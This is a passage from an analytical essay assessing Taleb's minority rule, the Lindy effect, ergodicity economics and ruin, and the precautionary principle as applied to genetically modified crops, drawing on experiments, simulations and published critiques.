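This does not show that Taleb's 3 percent should be 25 percent, because the players faced a different choice. They had a strong reason to match their partners and no reason to prefer one name over another. If committed players made up 3 percent of a group, a player who joined them on his own would lose an average of 9.4 cents a round, while one who kept the old name would gain 9.4 cents. By contrast, someone who drinks kosher lemonade loses nothing by it, whatever his friends drink.

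Even when 25 percent of players are committed to the new name, a player who switches to it alone loses an average of 5 cents a round. Centola and colleagues explain the tipping point by players' tendency to use the name they have met most often in about their last 12 rounds. With 25 percent committed, a player has about a 1.4 percent chance of having met the new name in at least seven of those 12. Each person who switches then makes it more likely that others will. In their model, the tipping point rises to about 40 percent if people remember 100 rounds, and falls below 10 percent if they like the new option twice as much as the old one. They do not expect the tipping point to be 25 percent in every setting.

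Later work supports that caution. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with AI language models as the players. The share of committed players needed to overturn a name ranged from 2 percent (one player in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group was already using. They also cite studies of human societies with estimates from 0.3 to 40 percent.

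In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Shymanski, Springer and Sen simulated people who copy the majority of their neighbours while a committed minority moves among them. In many versions of the simulation, the minority always won eventually, and its movement sped this up more than anything else did. This fits Taleb's condition that refusers be spread out, though the simulated people follow majorities rather than accommodate objectors.

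### Food, language and religion

Taleb argues that genetically modified food cannot succeed commercially unless more than 96 percent of people accept it. Some people refuse modified food and hardly anyone insists on it, which meets the first condition of the minority rule. But unmodified food often costs more, and labels let shops sell both, which weakens his argument. Taleb also claims that such crops are dangerous, but that claim does not depend on this one.

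The American evidence so far is against Taleb. Farmers there have planted more than 90 percent of their maize and soybean fields with modified varieties for over a decade, and supermarkets sell modified food next to products labelled "non-GMO". Shops in the European Union sell very little food labelled as modified, which fits his argument better, but a tiny minority doesn't explain it. Far more than 4 percent of Europeans dislike modified food, and EU law requires it to be approved and labelled.

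Taleb's language example meets the conditions at first. If one person at a meeting in Germany speaks no German and everyone speaks English, the meeting will be in English. But the Germans go home and speak German, because switching languages between meetings takes them almost no effort. The household model applies only if each group's choice carries over to the next level, and here it doesn't.

Taleb's argument about religion relies on rules about who may enter and leave. He writes that under Islamic law a child with one Muslim parent is Muslim, a non-Muslim man must convert to marry a Muslim woman, and nobody may leave the faith. If people married at random, these rules would work like the household model with groups of two, and a 3 percent minority would grow to 6 percent after one generation and 39 percent after four. In practice most people marry within their faith, which is equivalent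 to refusers sharing households in the model.

Taleb uses this argument to explain the growing Muslim share of Lebanon's population. The country has not held an official census since 1932, so nobody can say how much of the change came from conversion and how much from emigration or birth rates.

He also describes the early Christians as an intolerant minority who prevailed over tolerant pagans. Christianity became Rome's official religion only in 380, not in 323 as Advisor Perspectives states, after Constantine and most of his successors had favoured the church for decades. The pagans were not always tolerant, since the emperor Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians in 303. Christians did refuse to compromise, but imperial support explains their success at least as well.

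### Morals and the tolerance of the intolerant

Taleb thinks moral rules spread the same way, because the most intolerant person imposes virtue on everyone else. He says a few motivated activists are enough to get a book banned. A school library may well drop a book to end a quarrel, since most parents won't miss it. But a kosher eater only wants something he can eat himself, while the activist wants to stop other people from reading the book, and some of them will mind.

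Siegel compares the minority rule to an argument by the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in which the few people who gain a lot from a law work harder than the many who each lose a little. Bastiat's argument fits the book ban better than the household model does, but it fits soft drinks badly because the majority there loses almost nothing.

As another example, Taleb writes that it took seven or eight Poles to help one Jew during the Nazi occupation, but only one informer to turn in a dozen. The arithmetic is similar, since a secret shared with eight random people has a 22 percent chance of reaching an informer if 3 percent of people are informers. But this example has no flexible majority, because an informer succeeds by betraying people, not by being accommodated.

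Taleb's political conclusion resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's 1945 argument that the intolerant may destroy a society with unlimited tolerance. In the Penguin edition, Taleb writes that an intolerant minority "can control and destroy democracy", and he wants democracies to be intolerant of such minorities.

A party that would ban its rivals meets the first condition, since it refuses to tolerate them and they are willing to tolerate it. It fails the second, because the majority would lose its freedom by giving way. Election results also depend on the number of supporters rather than objectors, so a party with 3 percent of the vote usually wins few seats or none. Hitler's party won a third of the vote in the last election before he became chancellor, and he needed conservative politicians to put him in office.

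The household model fits politics only where the rules give each objector a veto. Until 1791, a single member of Poland-Lithuania's parliament could block legislation, and foreign powers bribed members to do so. Popper's worry about intolerant movements doesn't depend on a veto, and Taleb's arithmetic adds little to it. A government also can't use that arithmetic to decide which parties to ban. Popper would have suppressed intolerant movements only when argument and public opinion could not keep them in check.

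### Who pays for the refusal

The minority rule is connected to skin in the game because people who refuse something have to accept the consequences. A kosher eater goes hungry at a party without kosher food. His hosts accommodate him because he is willing to go hungry, and if he gave in after an hour, they would learn to ignore him. Likewise, a grocer has much more reason to listen to customers who pay extra to avoid genetically modified food than to people who only tell a pollster that they dislike it.

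But some people give up nothing by refusing, as when an activist who wants a book removed doesn't read it. And when refusers get their way, other people may bear some of the burden. In the top row of the caterer's table, 9.70 of the extra 10 goes on meals for guests who never asked for halal food. If the caterer raises his prices to cover it, those guests pay for a benefit that goes to somebody else, which is the kind of asymmetry Taleb objects to in banking. Taleb could reply that ten cents a meal is trivial and that nobody has hidden a risk. That is a good answer for halal catering, but not for the banned book, because the people who wanted to read it bear most of the loss.

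## Survival over time: the Lindy effect, ergodicity and ruin

Taleb distrusts experts who answer only to other experts, so he judges their work by whether it survives over time. A book or custom that has lasted for centuries has had many chances to disappear, and he thinks its survival is better evidence of its worth than the approval of any committee. He bases this on the Lindy effect, the claim that the expected remaining life of a non-perishable thing, such as a book or an idea, grows with its age.

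The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen popular with comedians. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord traces the name to a 1964 article by Albert Goldman on how a comedian's past exposure might predict the rest of his career. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned the anecdote into a statistical law in 1982, and Taleb developed it in *Antifragile*.

Suppose a book has lasted to age *t*₀, and its chance of still being in print at a later age *t* is (*t*₀/*t*)ᵃ. A book of age *t* then has an average of *t*/(*a* − 1) years left, as long as *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, a book that has been in print for 40 years can expect 40 more, and if it lasts another decade it can expect 50. (Taleb also writes that each year of survival "doubles" the remaining life expectancy, which is a slip, since each year adds only one.)

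The 40 years is an average, and a few very long-lived books pull it up. On the same curve, a 40-year-old book has only a 25 percent chance of lasting another 40 years, and half of them go out of print within 17. For people, the expected remaining time shrinks with age. A 40-year-old American can also expect to live about 40 more years, but an 80-year-old can expect only about nine, because the yearly risk of death rises steeply in old age.

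### Survival as a judge of ideas

In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb applies this test to psychology. Researchers repeated 100 studies published in leading psychology journals in 2008 and judged that only 39 had replicated, meaning that the new study found the same effect. Taleb conjectures that psychological findings with no precedent in the classics will not replicate. He matches cognitive dissonance with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and loss aversion with Livy's remark that people feel good things less keenly than bad ones.

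The conjecture has at least one clear counterexample. In 1935 John Ridley Stroop reported that people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in green. This effect is one of the most reliable findings in psychology, but it has no obvious classical antecedent. Antecedents are also easy to find after the fact, since there are old sayings on both sides of most questions. In a fair test, someone would search the classics before knowing which studies had replicated.

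An idea can also survive for a long time without being true. Astrology is more than two thousand years old, and doctors bled their patients for about as long. The patients had plenty at stake, but most would have recovered or died anyway, so nobody could easily see the harm. Taleb answers that beliefs should be judged by whether they help people survive, so a false belief can be rational. He mentions a custom in Papua New Guinea of not sleeping under dead trees, which protects people whatever their reason for it. This is a good defence of useful superstitions, but it doesn't cover bloodletting, which lasted even though it killed people.

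Ord's paper explains how something can show the Lindy effect without getting any stronger. If half of all new books have a 50 percent chance of going out of print each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance, the average risk for a new book is 25.5 percent. After five years nearly all the weak books have gone, and the average risk for the survivors is 2.6 percent, although no single book has become safer. A book's age is therefore evidence that it was durable from the start. Ord shows that the effect can appear even when each item is wearing out, provided its risk doesn't grow as fast as the risk of death does in old people.

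This undermines Taleb's division between perishable and non-perishable things. Many insects and frogs are perishable, yet their life expectancy rises with age for much of their lives because so many die young. It also weakens the link with *Antifragile*, where Taleb treats the effect as a sign that things are "aging in reverse".

Records of facts provide some evidence for the effect. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports that in all six groups of Wikipedia facts it examined, older entries were less likely to be superseded. In medical records, the exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule. Anyone who knew the schedule would ignore the Lindy effect, as we would for other things we know a lot about. Ord thinks age is a good guide when we have little other information, but Taleb often uses it to overrule people who do have other information.

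### One hundred gamblers and one gambler

In his chapter on risk, Taleb considers what survival means for a person who takes risks repeatedly. He imagines 100 people who each gamble in a casino for one day. If only the 28th goes bust, the 29th is unaffected, and the estimated chance of going bust in a day is about 1 percent. He then imagines his cousin Theodorus gambling there 100 days in a row. If Theodorus goes bust on day 28, he cannot gamble on any of the remaining days.

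The first calculation gives an ensemble average, the average result over many people who each take a risk once. The second concerns a time average, the average result for one person who takes the risk repeatedly. A process is ergodic if the two averages are equal. Here they differ because bankruptcy is an absorbing barrier, a state that nobody can leave. Reaching such a barrier is ruin, and it makes any later gain impossible.

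The two averages can also differ when nobody is ruined. Taleb draws on the work of the physicist Ole Peters. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) uses a coin toss that adds 50 percent to a player's wealth or takes away 40 percent. Across many people, average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, so a single player loses about 5 percent a round over time. The table compares this bet with a smaller version of it and with a bet that risks ruin.

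| Starting with $100 | Gain 50% or lose 40% of all wealth | Same bet with a quarter of wealth | 1% chance of losing everything, otherwise gain 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wealth after 100 rounds | $13,150 | $346 | $4,810 |
| Median wealth after 100 rounds | $0.52 | $186 | $0 |
| Chance of ruin within 100 rounds | 0 | 0 | 63% |

In the first column, only about 14 percent of players finish ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the average. A player can do better by betting less. If he stakes a quarter of his wealth each round, it grows over time by about 0.6 percent a round, the fastest rate this coin allows. Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann explain in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that the problem arises because each round multiplies the player's wealth. A rich player who instead always won $50 or lost $40 would gain an average of $5 a round, whether averaged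 across players or over time.

In the last column, 37 percent of players survive 100 rounds and become very rich, while the rest lose everything. Only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000 rounds. A gambler can limit this danger by betting only part of their money, but someone whose life is at risk can't risk only part of it.

### Does ruin defeat cost-benefit analysis?

Taleb's argument about ruin has four steps:

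1. Some activities carry a small chance of ruin each time.
2. People who survive them carry on, or take up others like them, so ruin becomes almost certain in the long run.
3. Ruin ends all later gains, so no finite benefit can make up for it.
4. Cost-benefit analysis, which weighs gains and harms by their probabilities, therefore can't justify such a risk.

Taleb illustrates this with Russian roulette for a prize of $1 million. He says a standard analysis would put the average gain at $833,333, because five players in six win, but that anyone who keeps playing will eventually die. That average leaves out the value of the lives lost. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million even when they weigh very small risks, and at that value even one game produces a loss on average.

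Economists also distinguish expected money from expected utility, which weighs outcomes by how much they matter to a person. *The Peters Paradox* gives the standard reply to Peters, that someone with logarithmic utility would turn down his bets. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so such a person would reject any chance of total loss, however small the chance and however large the prize. But someone whose utility is the square root of wealth would accept the bet in the last column of the table. Whether expected utility theory gives ruin as much weight as Taleb does therefore depends on the utility function.

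The second step holds if the risk stays the same, but not if it shrinks fast enough. If the chance of ruin starts at 1 percent and halves with each exposure, someone has about a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1/2 percent, 1/3 percent, 1/4 percent and so on, ruin is eventually certain, but the chance of surviving a million exposures is still 87 percent.

The expected time before a repeated risk kills someone can also be longer than a life. Someone who takes a 1 in 10 million risk of death every day for 50 years has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying from it. People accept risks like this to get to work, and it would be odd to call them irrational. Taleb is right that risks add up, so a man who smokes, rides a motorcycle and flies his own small plane can't judge each habit separately. But adding up the risks and comparing them with the benefits is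 just a more careful cost-benefit analysis.

His better reply is that an individual's death isn't the worst outcome. He ranks the survival of a family, a people, humanity and the natural world above that of any one person, who will die anyway. On this view, courage means risking oneself for something higher in the ranking. With this ranking, his argument no longer rules out everyday risks such as crossing the road, but it also applies to far fewer decisions. Most of the risks that people and companies take can't destroy humanity, so they can still use cost-benefit analysis for them.

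### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters draws a broader conclusion from the coin toss than Taleb's argument needs. He argues that economists have spent 350 years averaging over possible outcomes as if a person could pool his winnings with copies of himself in parallel universes. He would have people maximize the time-average growth of their wealth instead. This amounts to maximizing expected logarithmic utility for bets that multiply wealth, and expected money for bets that add or subtract fixed sums. On this view, people who seem cautious by temperament may be responding sensibly to their circumstances.

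Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility assumes nothing about time or parallel universes. It ranks the possible results of a choice, even a choice made only once. In their counterexample, someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides his wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving him with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, but with probability 0.0001 it multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000, which leaves essentially nothing. B gives him a more than 99.9 percent chance of $10 million, yet A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare disaster is so extreme.

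Nearly everyone would choose B, so growth can't be the right goal in every case. Peters's rule does much better over a long horizon, since after 10,000 rounds of B the disaster will probably have happened. But the example is an equal problem for logarithmic utility, which also favours A, and for the view that a small chance of ruin outweighs every benefit.

The economist Alexis Akira Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the theory makes few testable predictions and cannot answer ordinary questions such as how much to save for retirement. The advice it does offer can be risky. If shares return 6 percent on average with a volatility of 20 percent, and a safe asset returns 2 percent, maximizing growth means putting everything in shares. Under standard theory, an investor with logarithmic utility would do the same, but one who is four times as risk-averse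 would put in only a quarter.

Peters's theory predicts that people will be more cautious when bets multiply their wealth. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Participants started with about $155. On one day, abstract images increased or reduced this money by fixed sums, and on another day they multiplied it. After learning what each image did, participants made 312 choices between gambles in each condition. They were more cautious on the multiplying day, as predicted.

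Doctor and his co-authors criticized an early version of this experiment. The experimenters applied only 10 of the 312 choices, at the end of the session, and kept the final payout between zero and about $560. Participants therefore couldn't tell how a choice would affect their payout, especially on the multiplying day. People tend to avoid gambles with unknown odds, which could explain the extra caution.

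A larger replication answers much of this. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, showed 58 participants their wealth on screen and applied every choice immediately. All 58 were more cautious when bets multiplied their wealth than when bets added to it. On a scale where Peters's theory predicts 0 for adding and 1 for multiplying, the group estimates were about 0.10 and 1.06. This close match to a precise prediction weakens Toda's complaint. A Brussels experiment by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), was less favourable, since the shift appeared only when people had to decide quickly.

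The replication compares Peters's theory with a version of expected utility in which a person's attitude to risk never changes, and economists have known for decades that people depart from simple versions of expected utility. Participants also did not risk their own money, so the results provide little evidence about how people treat ruin. Peters and Alexander Adamou published a textbook on the theory in 2025. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (Abramowitz, 2025) adopts their axiom that people seek to maximize the time-average growth rate of their capital. This axiom is an assumption about what people want, much as a utility function is.

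### The precautionary principle and modified crops

Taleb's worry about the survival of humanity doesn't depend on Peters being right about economics. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turn that worry into a rule for governments. Under this rule, nobody should take an action that might severely harm everyone without near-certainty that it is safe, and those who propose it must supply the proof. The paper applies the rule only to irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Taleb and his colleagues argue that such harm is infinite because it lasts forever, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any benefit.

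By this test they accept small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do local damage of a kind engineers have studied at length. (Taleb discloses that an American nuclear industry association had paid him to lecture.) They reject genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly. Traditional breeders make small changes in many places, so a bad variety tends to die out locally. A company that moves a gene between species can put the result in fields and processed food across the world within a few years.

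The distinction between local and global harm is useful, but treating any chance of global ruin as infinitely bad implies, implausibly, that a policy with a 1 in 10 chance of ending humanity is no worse than one with a 1 in a billion chance. A government could instead choose the policy with the lowest chance of ruin, but then it would have to estimate probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. Taleb and his co-authors estimate probabilities informally when they treat natural variations as practically safe because the Earth has survived trillions of them.

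Taleb and his co-authors are much less willing to count the record of modified crops as evidence of safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no evidence that these foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and his co-authors would answer that surviving one game of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. But that analogy assumes a known danger, and whether modified crops carry one is the point in dispute. Decades of harvests are some evidence that they don't, though they can't rule out a slow or rare disaster. The case for global ruin also needs a plausible way for it to happen. Maize, for example, barely survives without farmers, so it is unlikely to spread out of control.

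Going without these crops carries risks too. Golden rice is genetically engineered to contain a source of vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Taleb and his co-authors call the appeal to famine "deceitful" and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. They blame hunger on bad policy and note that golden rice has alternatives, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. Fortified food is an alternative where it reaches the children who need it, but many children still go without.

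The risk of refusing genetically modified crops is not always local either. Taleb and his co-authors warn that growing one crop over huge areas risks disaster, citing the Irish potato famine. Those potatoes were not genetically modified, and a resistance gene is one possible defence against the next blight. If a disease threatened wheat everywhere and a modified variety could resist it, planting that variety and refusing it might each carry a small chance of catastrophe. The precautionary principle would then count against both choices, and a government would have to decide which chance was smaller.
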